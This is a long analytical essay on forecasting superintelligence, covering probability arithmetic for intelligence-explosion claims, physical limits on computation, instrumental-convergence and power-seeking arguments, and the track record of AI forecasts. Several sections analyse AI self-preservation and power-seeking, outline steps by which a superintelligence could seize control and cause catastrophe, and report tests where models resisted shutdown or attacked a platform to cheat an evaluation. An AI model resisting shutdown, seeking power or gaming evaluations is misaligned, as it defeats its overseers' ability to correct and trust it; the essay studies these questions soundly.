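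Automating most software work requires neither superintelligence nor an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, staff at leading AI companies already hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some no longer write any code. The best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks that take seconds in 2023. An explosion driven by software would require this kind of automation, so anyone who doubts that AI can take over software work has a reason to doubt the explosion too. But programmers could lose their present jobs even if no explosion occurs.

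Large effects on the labour market don't depend on an intelligence explosion either. Chan and colleagues list labour disruption among the risks that an explosion would bring forward, which implies that they expect it eventually even without one. In the first of two stages Amodei describes, AI does 90% of a job better than people can, and workers concentrate on the other 10%, become far more productive and may earn more. In the second, AI becomes so cheap and so widely capable that most people may have nothing to contribute to the economy. The first stage would transform many jobs. The second requires AI that can replace people at nearly everything for less than they cost, but that AI needn't be far better than the best people.

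### What a lower probability changes

Readers who become more sceptical about an intelligence explosion should lower their confidence in some of these claims much more than in others. If S is an intelligence explosion and C is a claim about the future, then

P(C) = P(C if S) × P(S) + P(C if not S) × P(not S)

Suppose someone lowers the chance of an explosion from 0.3 to 0.1. All the numbers here are illustrative, not estimates.

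| Claim | Probability if S | Probability if not S | P(C) when P(S) is 0.3 | P(C) when P(S) is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small lead becomes decisive | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.215 | 0.105 |
| AI does most software work | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.915 | 0.905 |

The probability of a decisive lead starts at 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.215. Lowering the probability of an explosion, P(S), from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts this by about half but barely changes the probability of the claim about software work. The change in each claim's probability is the gap between its two conditional probabilities multiplied by the change in P(S), so it is 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 for the decisive lead and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for software work. Even if an explosion were proved impossible, the probabilities would be 0.05 for the decisive lead and 0.9 for software work. The 0.05 allows for other ways of gaining such a lead, such as cutting a rival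 off from advanced chips.

The formula also shows why "singularity" needs a definition. Suppose a reader accepts 0.6 and 0.05 for the decisive lead and then asks three experts how likely a singularity is. The first means growth that reaches infinity and says 0. The second means an intelligence explosion and says 0.1. The third means superintelligence at any speed and says 0.5. The reader calculates 0.05, 0.105 and 0.325 for the same claim, though the experts may agree about everything that will happen. Only the second expert's answer fits the formula, because 0.6 and 0.05 assume that "singularity" means an intelligence explosion.

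A person who defines the singularity as superintelligence can still get the right answer by using conditional probabilities that fit that definition. Suppose that explosions always produce superintelligence, and that they account for 0.1 of its total probability of 0.5, or a fifth. Suppose also that the probability of a decisive lead is 0.6 after an explosion and 0.05 otherwise, whether superintelligence arrives slowly or not at all. The probability of a decisive lead given superintelligence is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16. The total is 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.105, the same as for the expert who meant an explosion. So any definition works if a person uses it consistently, and the mistake is to combine conditional probabilities based on one definition with a probability of a singularity based on another.

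### Chains of steps and other routes

Many forecasts about superintelligence depend on several steps, and critics can make them look very unlikely by multiplying the steps' probabilities. Luuk gives the conditions for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks of its creation. Put simply, it has to exist, have or quickly acquire the knowledge it needs, quickly turn that knowledge into control over something important, become able to cause a catastrophe as a result, and quickly cause one, either on its own initiative or for someone else. Luuk asks which steps are plausible but doesn't assign them probabilities. A critic who gave each of the five steps a probability of 0.5 would get 0.5⁵, or about 3%, for the whole forecast.

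This calculation is correct only if the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. A system that can quickly learn secrets by breaking into computers is also likely to be good at taking control of computers. The critic should estimate the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If those probabilities are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the result is about 23%, more than seven times as high. Dependence can also lower the result. If the break-ins alert the people who guard power stations and banks, the system may find it harder to take control.

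Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives too low a result if people overlook one of the ways to complete a step. In Luuk's chain, the system may already have the knowledge it needs, or it may acquire it quickly. If there is a 0.3 chance that it already has the knowledge and, if it doesn't, a 0.2 chance that it acquires it fast enough, the step has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. A critic who assumed that every catastrophe requires new research would give it only 0.2.

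Partly for this reason, Luuk's argument about slow experiments covers only some dangers. It leaves out purely digital attacks and cases in which a dangerous machine already exists and only a weak password protects it. It also doesn't rule out a catastrophe that takes years, because the chain describes only a fast one.

People who worry about AI can make the opposite mistake by treating alternative routes to disaster as independent. Suppose there are three routes, each with a probability of 0.2. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. But suppose all three require superintelligence, which has a probability of 0.3, and each has an independent two-in-three chance of leading to disaster if superintelligence exists. Each route still has a probability of 0.2, but the chance of at least one is now 0.3 × (1 − (1/3)³), or about 29%. Adding more such routes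 could never raise the total above 30%.

### Whether superintelligence could do anything physics allows

Some forecasters assume that a superintelligence could do whatever the laws of physics permit, and conclude that any technology consistent with those laws will soon follow. Nielsen used the name "Defeatist Hypothesis" for the view that new technology will enable everything physics allows, so trying to predict anything is pointless. He replied that even if the first part were true, people would still have much to learn about what physics allows.

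The first half is doubtful too, at least as a claim about the near future. A machine could exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work and still be unable to do everything possible, and we can't infer from the laws of physics how long anything will take. Luuk illustrates this with Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the measurements of light that pointed towards the theory. No law of physics prevented its discovery in the third century BC, but many other people had to do their work first.

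Molecular manufacturing, which would build products atom by atom, is a good test. In 1998 Bostrom thought a superintelligence should be able to develop it quickly. He concluded that if it couldn't, some of the most radical possibilities, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer within days, would not occur. Chan and colleagues include atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades. But they warn that even AI that is generally superior to people might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time.

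The time a superintelligence would need for an engineering project depends on how many experiments the work requires and how long each one takes. Suppose engineers have to build 40 prototypes one after another, and each takes a month to design and a month to build and test. The project takes 80 months. A superintelligence that designed each prototype instantly would still need 40 months to build and test them. But it might also learn so much from simulations and from each test that it needed only ten prototypes, and it might invent equipment that could build and test one in a week. The project would then take ten weeks. These numbers are invented, but people who disagree about molecular manufacturing are in effect disagreeing about which result is closer to the truth.

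Amodei expects something in between. He compares adding intelligence to hiring pilots, which does little for an air force that has run out of planes. Besides the laws of physics, intelligent machines could face limits such as a lack of data, the time it takes to grow cells and build hardware, and people's reluctance to change their laws and habits. Some systems are also too chaotic for any intelligence to predict far ahead. He thinks these limits will slow AI a great deal at first, but that AI will gradually find ways around many of them, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces slow experiments on animals.

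History offers some evidence that a lack of cleverness can hold back discovery. CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, comes from an immune system that scientists had noticed in bacteria in the 1980s. Amodei points out that it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. He thinks that scientists who were better at making connections might make hundreds of such discoveries. This is a reasonable inference from several cases in biology, but he chose those cases, and they include only successes, not ideas that looked equally promising and failed in the laboratory.

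Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence could work out a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that even correct reasoning needs confirmation, and cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. The example is weaker than it looks, because much of the delay came from building a large enough machine, which better engineers might have done sooner, and anyone willing to trust the theory could have relied on it from the start. But in 1964 nobody could be sure which theories to trust. Particle physicists today have many ingenious theories and, as Amodei says, too little data to choose between them. A superintelligence that had to choose between several designs for an atomic assembler might also have too little data.

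MacAskill and Moorhouse make the best case that experiments won't hold AI back much. They point out that with so much intellectual labour, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research to planning the most useful experiments and analysing the results. AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and direct people and later robots to run many others in parallel. They add that technology as a whole could make a century of progress in a decade even if some fields stood still, as long as mathematics, computing and other fields that need few experiments advanced fast enough.

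That last point supports their general forecast but not a forecast about any particular technology, since molecular manufacturing, for example, could be one of the fields that make no progress. Their other points do apply to molecular manufacturing, but least to experiments that have to happen in sequence, because tests can't be run in parallel when each depends on the result of the last.

*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online reply to Amodei, questions how anyone could be confident that nothing could speed up or avoid the bottlenecks he describes. That is a fair objection to a claim that molecular manufacturing will certainly take decades, but it gives no reason to expect a shortcut. Forecasting atomic assemblers within a month of superintelligence requires assuming that the work will need few experiments in sequence and that the right materials and equipment will already be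 available. Forecasting them within fifty years doesn't require those assumptions, but it still requires assuming that someone, human or machine, will want to build them.

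## What can be predicted about a world with superintelligence

Whether atomic assemblers ever exist depends partly on whether anyone wants to build them, and a superintelligence's wants are among the hardest things to know in advance. Forecasters have therefore looked for predictions that hold whatever it wants, and for ways to narrow down what it might want. Arguments from physics and mathematics are the most reliable because they require no assumptions about the machine's character. Arguments from its goals, its makers' values or competition between machines give more detail, but they depend on more assumptions, any of which may be false.

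### What no machine can do

In the 1998 debate, Nielsen suggested starting with what is impossible. Under Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has evidence that this can happen, so faster-than-light signals are probably impossible too. The nearest star beyond the Sun is just over four light years away, so we can predict that a superintelligence that sends a question to a probe there will wait more than eight years for the answer.

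People can also find new limits without finding new physics. Nielsen's example is a 1982 proof, by two groups of researchers, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof uses only elementary facts of quantum mechanics known since the 1920s.

Mathematics also sets limits. Nielsen cited Succinct Circuit Value, a problem that asks for the output of an enormous logic circuit, given only a short description of it. Mathematicians have proved that ordinary computer programs can't solve it efficiently, because the time needed for the hardest cases grows too fast as the description gets longer. Nielsen said that the proof also covers quantum computers, but it is only widely believed, not proved, that they can't solve the problem efficiently. Nobody has proved this even for ordinary programs that can make random choices.

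Physics limits how fast any computer can run. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the maximum for a computer with a mass of one kilogram. To perform a logical operation, such as changing a 0 to a 1, a computer has to move from one physical state to another that is distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this of πħ/2E, where E is the computer's average energy and ħ, Planck's reduced constant, is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. The maximum number of operations per second is therefore

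2E/πħ

A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy, by Einstein's formula E = mc². A computer that used all of it for computing would perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors wouldn't raise the total, because each would have less energy and run more slowly.

Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will reach this limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a stricter limit from the effects of gravity. It is about a thousand times lower for a computer that works in parallel and a billion times lower for one that works step by step.

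Lloyd's limit rules out the infinitely fast computers in Solomonoff's example, but not an intelligence explosion. A one-kilogram computer performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 119 doublings in speed to reach the limit. That would take nearly 240 years at one doubling every two years, or just under ten years at one a month.

Even a computer at the physical limit couldn't solve every problem. If the hardest cases of a problem take 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the description in bits, Lloyd's computer could need about 10³⁸ years to solve a case described in 320 bits, the equivalent of 40 characters of text. But a superintelligence might rarely need to solve such cases. For example, a delivery company can use a good route even if a slightly shorter one exists.

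Predictions of this kind fail if the theory behind them is wrong or if someone finds a way around their conditions. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold using non-radioactive chemical reagents. A nineteenth-century chemist who made this prediction without the condition about reagents would have been wrong, because physicists have since turned minute amounts of lead into gold in particle accelerators.

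Yampolskiy also quotes an argument from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations even though the universe is vast and old. If faster-than-light travel were possible, civilisations from much further away could have reached us, and their absence would be even harder to explain. Their absence is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because there may be no other civilisations.

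Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Relativity sets the maximum speed but doesn't imply that the machine would leave Earth, so Bostrom also needs a premise about the machine's goals.

### What almost any goal requires

Someone who wants to visit Paris and someone who wants to visit Tokyo both need money. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would share certain drives for a similar reason, and Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. The argument runs:

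1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, because being intelligent doesn't make an agent want one thing rather than another.
2. For most final goals, a superintelligence would be more likely to succeed if it survived, kept the same goal, became more capable and gained resources.
3. A superintelligence will pursue whatever makes it more likely to succeed.
4. So a superintelligence will probably pursue survival, an unchanged goal, greater ability and more resources, whatever its final goal is.

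In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi has a reason to acquire unlimited matter to build computers, and to eliminate anyone who might interfere. The argument implies that a superintelligence would resist shutdown even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for idealised agents. They define an agent's power as how well it could do, on average, across a wide range of goals. Suppose a goal gives each outcome a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that can choose the better of two outcomes has more power than an agent stuck with one, because it can expect a reward of 2/3 rather than 1/2.

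Their main proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is the best outcome for a goal, swapping its reward with that of another permanent outcome gives a goal for which that other outcome is best. Goals for which shutdown is best therefore can't outnumber those for which any one of the alternatives is best. If an agent can end up in ten permanent outcomes, including shutdown, then shutdown is best under only a tenth of the ways to assign them ten different rewards.

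Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player that walks into a ghost reaches the "game over" screen and stays there, while a player that survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore better for most goals, even though most have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

The theorem covers agents that always act optimally in a finite world they can observe completely. The result about shutdown also requires them to care only about their long-run average reward. The theorem doesn't show that such agents would overpower anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that they would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say that nobody yet understands formally when this would happen.

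The count also depends on how the model divides up outcomes. If a machine could care about the world it left behind, "shutdown" would be many outcomes instead of one, and many more goals might favour it. The count also gives every goal equal weight, whereas designers try to choose good ones.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later extended the theory from optimal agents to agents that learn. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that researchers have also measured power-seeking in AI systems trained in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. But it warns against using theorems about optimal agents to predict what trained systems will do.

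### Why wanting power may not follow

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to acquire resources first.

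Gallow then asks what a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires would do. He proves that, for any two acts, it is as likely to prefer the first as the second. For example, if it can either seize a power station or leave it alone, and nothing further depends on the choice, there is a 50% chance that it prefers to seize the station.

He does find three biases in his imaginary machine, which tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later. To see how the last bias arises, suppose the machine is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. It takes the first prize only if that is its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it waits.

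This is close to what Turner and colleagues found, since both results come from counting the outcomes an act leaves open. Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or power. He imagines a machine that can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette. It gets the same choice again only if it plays and survives. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, the machine has eleven possible plans, ten of which involve playing at least once, so a machine equally likely to adopt any of them would probably risk its life.

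The example proves Gallow's point, but it works only because risking death in the game leads to further choices. Death usually ends an agent's choices, so a bias towards having more choices would usually favour survival. Gallow's doubt about the final step to human extinction is harder to answer. Other people's decisions often force us to make decisions, so a superintelligence might face fewer choices in a world without humans.

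Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose a machine can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that would make it choose the first. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so a machine with random desires would prefer to keep them two times out of three.

Helena Ward and Jen Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. That may be right, but a machine could keep its goals without being rationally required to. If it judges every option by its present goals, including the option of changing them, it will usually keep them, because changing them would make its present goals harder to achieve.

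Another objection is that agents usually have more than one goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that predicting catastrophe requires showing both that power would be useful to machines and that they would be willing to disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare machines to states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

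A little concern for people is enough to protect them only when the machine can do nearly as well at its main task without seizing control. Suppose it values success at that task at 100 points and counts the harm that seizing control would do to people as a loss of 20. If seizing control would raise its chance of success from 90% to 99%, it would gain 9 points and lose 20, so it wouldn't do it. If seizing control would raise that chance from 10% to 99%, it would gain 89 points for the same loss, so it would go ahead.

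Even a cautious version of the thesis may predict little. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that we often can't say which of an agent's options would bring it more power unless we know its final goals. A general's army is more useful than a banker's fortune for some goals and less useful for others. Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence without rivals might have such a chance, but one with many equals would not.

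Tests of AI models from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence. In a typical test, researchers give a model a task and lead it to believe that someone is about to shut it down or replace it. Some models have tried to prevent this. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation also went far beyond their task. So AI systems can already take harmful steps towards a goal without being asked to.

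These tests don't show that a superintelligence would seek power whatever its goal. Today's models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to survive, so a model that resists shutdown may be imitating them. Researchers could investigate this by varying the task. If a model resists only when shutdown would stop it from finishing, it is probably treating survival as a means. Resistance that occurs regardless of the task would need another explanation. Good behaviour in a test is also inconclusive, because the model may have recognised the test or been unable to do anything else.

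### The values of its makers

Convergence would tell us what a superintelligence pursues on the way to its goal, but not what it does once it has the resources. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that people could predict this from the values of whoever builds it. He called his idea the track hypothesis, because he pictured history running along one of a few tracks, each ending in a different final state. Its premises are:

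1. The makers of the first superintelligence will be able to give it values.
2. The superintelligence will keep those values.
3. It will have enough power to make the world fit them.
4. For each value that influential people might plausibly hold, there is a state of the world that realises it as fully as possible.

If all four are true, the world will end up in one of these states. For example, if the makers care only about pleasure, the superintelligence will gradually rearrange all the matter it can reach to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom thought there were fairly few plausible values, so a forecaster would have a short list of possible futures.

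He admitted that the list might tell us less than we would like. Someone could be certain that the future would contain as much pleasure as possible and still have no idea what the universe would look like, because it is hard to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. They also could not imagine what such intense pleasure would feel like.

The hypothesis holds only if the makers pass on their values. In 1998 Bostrom thought they would fail to do so only through a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence might want to turn the universe into park benches, but couldn't see why anyone would build one that did. By 2014 he was arguing that existential catastrophe might be the default outcome, because a superintelligence was unlikely to share human values unless its makers took great care. He still believed that its values would shape the future, but no longer thought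 people could easily infer them from the values of its makers.

The makers might also pass on their values only in part. Gallow notes that training a machine for a task seems more likely to make it want to do that task than to give it any other desire. A forecaster might therefore learn something from how a company trains its AI, even if the result isn't what the company intended. But the final state of the world may depend on small differences in what the machine wants. A machine that wants people to be happy and one that wants people to report being happy would behave alike in many tests, but might create very different worlds if they had unlimited power.

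Competition would undermine the prediction too. Suppose one superintelligence wants to cover a continent with forests and another with cities. If neither can defeat the other, they may divide the continent, or waste much of it in a war. Either way, the result differs from what either would have produced alone, and forecasting it requires knowing how strong each side is and how well they bargain. Bostrom suspected there wouldn't be several independent agents, but he gave no argument for this in his account of the hypothesis.

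### When many machines compete

Hanson's approach is most useful if the track hypothesis fails. If many machines compete, natural selection and market prices may limit what they can do, whatever their makers wanted. Finney suggests (in Finney and colleagues) that Hanson's reasoning from selection might be one of the simple, correct conclusions people could draw about minds far beyond their own.

Selection requires that machines differ in how fast they multiply, that copies inherit these differences, and that nobody stops the faster ones. Suppose 1% of machines belong to a type that grows by 12% a year, while the rest grow by 10%. The faster type will make up half of all machines after about 255 years, or about 21 years if those rates are monthly. If these conditions hold, most machines should eventually have whatever goals and habits lead to rapid copying, even if nobody wanted this.

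A single dominant machine or an enforceable treaty could make the prediction false by banning unauthorised copies. The prediction might also take a long time to come true. Natural selection produced humans, yet people chose to have fewer children as they became richer. Selection may eventually favour people who want large families, but a forecast of the twenty-first century's population based on that argument would have been badly wrong.

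Competition might quickly lower the price of work that machines can do. Suppose a machine can do an accountant's job for $2 an hour, including the cost of the computer it runs on, and anyone can make another copy. A company that charges $50 an hour for the machine will lose its customers to one that charges $40, and so on until the price is close to $2. Human accountants will then have to accept about the same pay, find customers who prefer a person, or do something else. We can predict this without understanding how the machine thinks, provided that customers regard the work as equally good, computers are plentiful, and neither a monopoly nor the law restricts the copies.

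Growth forecasts depend on still more assumptions, and the choice of which trend to extend can change the result greatly. In the 1998 posts, Hanson estimated that the economy might double every two years if computers came to dominate it and computing power kept growing at the rate of the time. Ten years later, he extrapolated from the farming and industrial revolutions instead and suggested that the economy might double every week to every month, 24 to 104 times as fast. He had made the earlier estimate only for the sake of argument, so he wasn't contradicting himself.

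Neither growth rate could last. An economy that doubled every month would be about 10³⁶ times as large after ten years. Limits on matter and energy, or the difficulty of putting new ideas to use, would slow it long before then. Finney suspected that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than people could implement. If he is right, forecasters need to know how fast an economy run by machines could absorb new ideas, which they can't learn from the growth rates of earlier eras.

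### How much detail each method gives

The methods differ in how much they describe and how much they rule out. The table applies each to the question of what will happen to the Moon in the fifty years after superintelligence arrives. The scenario in the last row is invented.

| Method | What it implies about the Moon | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A computer made from all of it couldn't exceed about 4 × 10⁷³ operations per second | Whether anyone will build anything there |
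| Convergent goals | A superintelligence would probably have some reason to use its material | Whether other reasons would outweigh this one |
| Makers' values | It stays as it is if they wanted to preserve it, and becomes computers if they wanted as much computation as possible | Who the makers are, and whether the machine shares their values |
| Competition | Someone will mine it once mining pays | When that will be, and whether a treaty will prevent it |
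| A detailed scenario | Robots land near the south pole in 2041 and cover a tenth of the surface with solar panels by 2049 | Everything, if the story is wrong |

The figure in the first row is the most secure. It rules out infinitely many futures, but they all contain a lunar computer faster than anyone could ever need, so it is hard to think of a decision that would depend on the figure. The scenario would be much more useful to someone planning a lunar base if they could rely on it, but every detail makes the whole story less likely. Accepting the scenario as possible also doesn't rule out any other future, including those in which the robots land in 2045 or never land.

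The three methods in between mostly yield conditional predictions. For example, an astronomer who hopes the far side of the Moon will stay free of machinery could use them to learn what that depends on, but not whether it will happen. It depends on what the makers of superintelligence want, whether they can pass those goals on to it, and whether anyone can enforce a treaty.

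## When speculation about AI's future is worth doing

Anyone who speculates about AI, meaning they reason about futures for which nobody has direct evidence or a track record, has to choose between that and working on present problems. An astronomer who hopes to keep machinery off the far side of the Moon faces a similar choice. She can learn from forecasters that a treaty would help, and she can campaign for one without knowing whether superintelligence will ever exist. But satellites already leave streaks across her colleagues' photographs, and campaigning for the treaty leaves her less time to work on that problem.

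### From "if" to "then"

Philosophers argued about this choice almost twenty years ago in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised ethicists who were already debating immortality and mind-reading machines. He noticed that they tended to start with a possible development and end with a consequence that demanded immediate attention, dropping the "if" along the way. He accepted that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Without the "if", the argument makes anyone who questions immortality research today complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

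Arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way. It is reasonable to say that if machines become superintelligent, they may take control of the world. But the conclusion that governments must prepare now for machines that take control needs further premises about how likely this is, how soon it might happen and what preparation could achieve.

Extrapolated trends make the slide easier. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words on a screen by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and at a similar rate, according to the minutes, it might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that a spelling device wasn't a step towards transmitting thoughts. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported implants that produced 62 and 78 words a minute,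 up to about half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic but not absurd. Nordmann was right that the machines wouldn't read thoughts, since these implants decode a person's attempt to speak.

In 2006, Bostrom argued that it was important to consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, because any scenario without it makes a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann also objected to this argument, which he thought treated a lack of certainty as a reason for concern. He was right that failing to rule something out is a poor reason to study it, because nobody can rule out an alien landing next year. But the case for studying human-level AI no longer depends on Bostrom's argument, because there is now evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

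Nordmann also complained that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people waste on implausible futures when present developments need it. He contrasted debates about such futures with the one about global warming, in which nobody called for an ethics of life under water and people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, then looked for ways to stop it.

The history of nanotechnology offers some support. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described self-replicating machines that might turn the world into "grey goo". King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, think this scenario probably distracted ethicists from the toxicity of real nanomaterials. Drexler later said that fear of grey goo was interfering with research. Thorstad reports that belief in the singularity contributed to a shift in charitable giving from global health to preventing existential catastrophe.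 Health programmes lost money as a result, though whether that money was wasted depends on whether the danger is real.

Debate about present practices can crowd out other concerns, just as speculation can. King and colleagues also describe how debate about stem cells concentrated on the moral status of the embryos being destroyed and neglected informed consent and the exploitation of women. Their best case for looking ahead is the Human Genome Project, which spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 its director, Francis Collins, imagined that by 2010 doctors would prescribe preventive drugs based on a patient's genes. That date was much too early, but the preparatory work still helped lawmakers write rules on the use of genetic information.

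Critics of Nordmann accepted that attention is scarce but argued that priorities should depend on how much is at stake as well as how likely it is. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of ten lives, while a 50% chance of losing ten lives is an expected loss of five. If ethicists discussed only what was already happening or very likely, they could give no guidance on research until its results had arrived.

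In *Apocalyptomania*, Howard sees a danger in rationing speculation this way. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, then even a slight chance of it outweighs every possible benefit of AI. That is true, but infinite values also make the method useless to alarmists, because a one-in-ten risk and a one-in-a-trillion risk would have the same infinite expected loss, leaving no reason to prefer the smaller. The method works with finite values, unless the probability is tiny and invented. Someone who makes up a chance of one in a billion could just as easily have said one in a trillion, which would make the expected loss a thousand times smaller.

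### What a study is worth

Expected value can also show whether it is worth finding out more. The value of information is the amount by which learning something improves the expected result of a decision. Suppose a government could spend $4 billion preparing for a fast transition to superintelligence. The preparation would avert a loss of $60 billion if the transition came and achieve nothing otherwise. If the probability is 0.05, the expected benefit is 0.05 × $60 billion = $3 billion, which is less than the cost, so the government shouldn't prepare. It should prepare only if the probability is above 4/60, or about 0.067.

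Suppose researchers offer a study that has a 1-in-4 chance of raising the probability to 0.15. Otherwise, the probability falls to about 0.017, because the weighted average of the two must be 0.05. If the probability rises, preparing has an expected benefit of 9 and a net gain of 5. If it falls, the government does nothing, as it would have done without the study. The study is worth 5 × 1/4 = 1.25, so the government should pay for it if it costs less than that.

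| Study | Possible results | What the government does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.15 or about 0.017 | Prepares after the higher result | 1.25 |
| Uninformative | 0.04 or 0.06 | Never prepares | 0 |
| Perfect | 1 or 0 | Prepares if the transition is coming | 2.8 |

The second study may be excellent research, but it is worth nothing to this government because either result would leave the probability below 0.067. The last row shows the upper limit. Even an infallible forecast would be worth only 0.05 × (60 − 4) = 2.8, because there is a 95% chance that it would confirm the decision not to prepare.

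Reassuring evidence can be valuable too. If the probability had started at 0.1, the government would already be preparing, and a study that lowered it to 0.02 could save the 4 it was about to spend. Thorstad describes real decisions of this kind. Companies already charge to freeze the bodies and brains of people who hope that future technology will revive them. Someone who expects a singularity soon might even choose to be frozen alive, which is fatal, in the hope of preserving their brain better, and evidence that the singularity is far off could save their life.

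Strong unpredictability would make all such studies worthless. The figure of 60 estimates how much preparing now would improve the world after superintelligence arrives, and nobody could justify that or any other figure. Even proof that a fast transition was coming would give us no reason to prepare for what came after it. The only preparations worth making would be those whose benefits came before superintelligence arrived.

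Weak unpredictability reduces the study's value but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the government thinks its preparation has only a 50% chance of working. The expected benefit of preparing after the alarming result falls from 9 to 4.5, and the net gain falls from 5 to 0.5, so the study is worth about 0.13, a tenth as much as before. But once the probability has risen to 0.15, a different study, one that finds out for certain whether the preparation works, would be worth 2, because the government could avoid paying for preparation that doesn't work.

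The value of speculating now also depends on when the transition will happen. An answer is useless if we reach it after the transition, but evidence that the transition is distant is a reason to wait. Thorstad points out that later generations will be richer and better informed, and that safety methods designed for today's AI may not suit its successors, just as methods designed for older, logic-based programs may not suit today's models.

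### The record of AI forecasts

In practice the government would have to get its probabilities from forecasters. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. In more than a third, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'. The research group AI Impacts later traced this second finding to a mistake in constructing and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. On re-analysis, researchers working specifically on human-level AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This doesn't show which group knew more, because people who think human-level AI is near are more likely to choose to work on it.

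Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large philanthropic grants towards AI safety, commissioned a review of old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He concluded in 2022 that the record of futurists was fine, with Asimov's the most impressive. The programmer Dan Luu replied that the graders had been too generous. Luu reviewed other futurists himself and found that most of those who made sweeping predictions about many fields were right less than a tenth of the time. He scored Kurzweil at about 7%, while Kurzweil had given himself 86% on an earlier set of predictions.

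The dispute is partly about vagueness, since a generous grader can find some truth in almost any loose prediction. Luu found that the forecasters who did well usually knew one field in depth or predicted that dramatic change wouldn't happen. This is a reason for caution about forecasting the whole future of civilisation from a single trend, but he studied mostly popular writers, whose failures don't show how well a careful specialist would do.

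Recent forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict results a year ahead. They expected the best score on a test of competition mathematics to rise from about 7% to 13%, but it reached 50%. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

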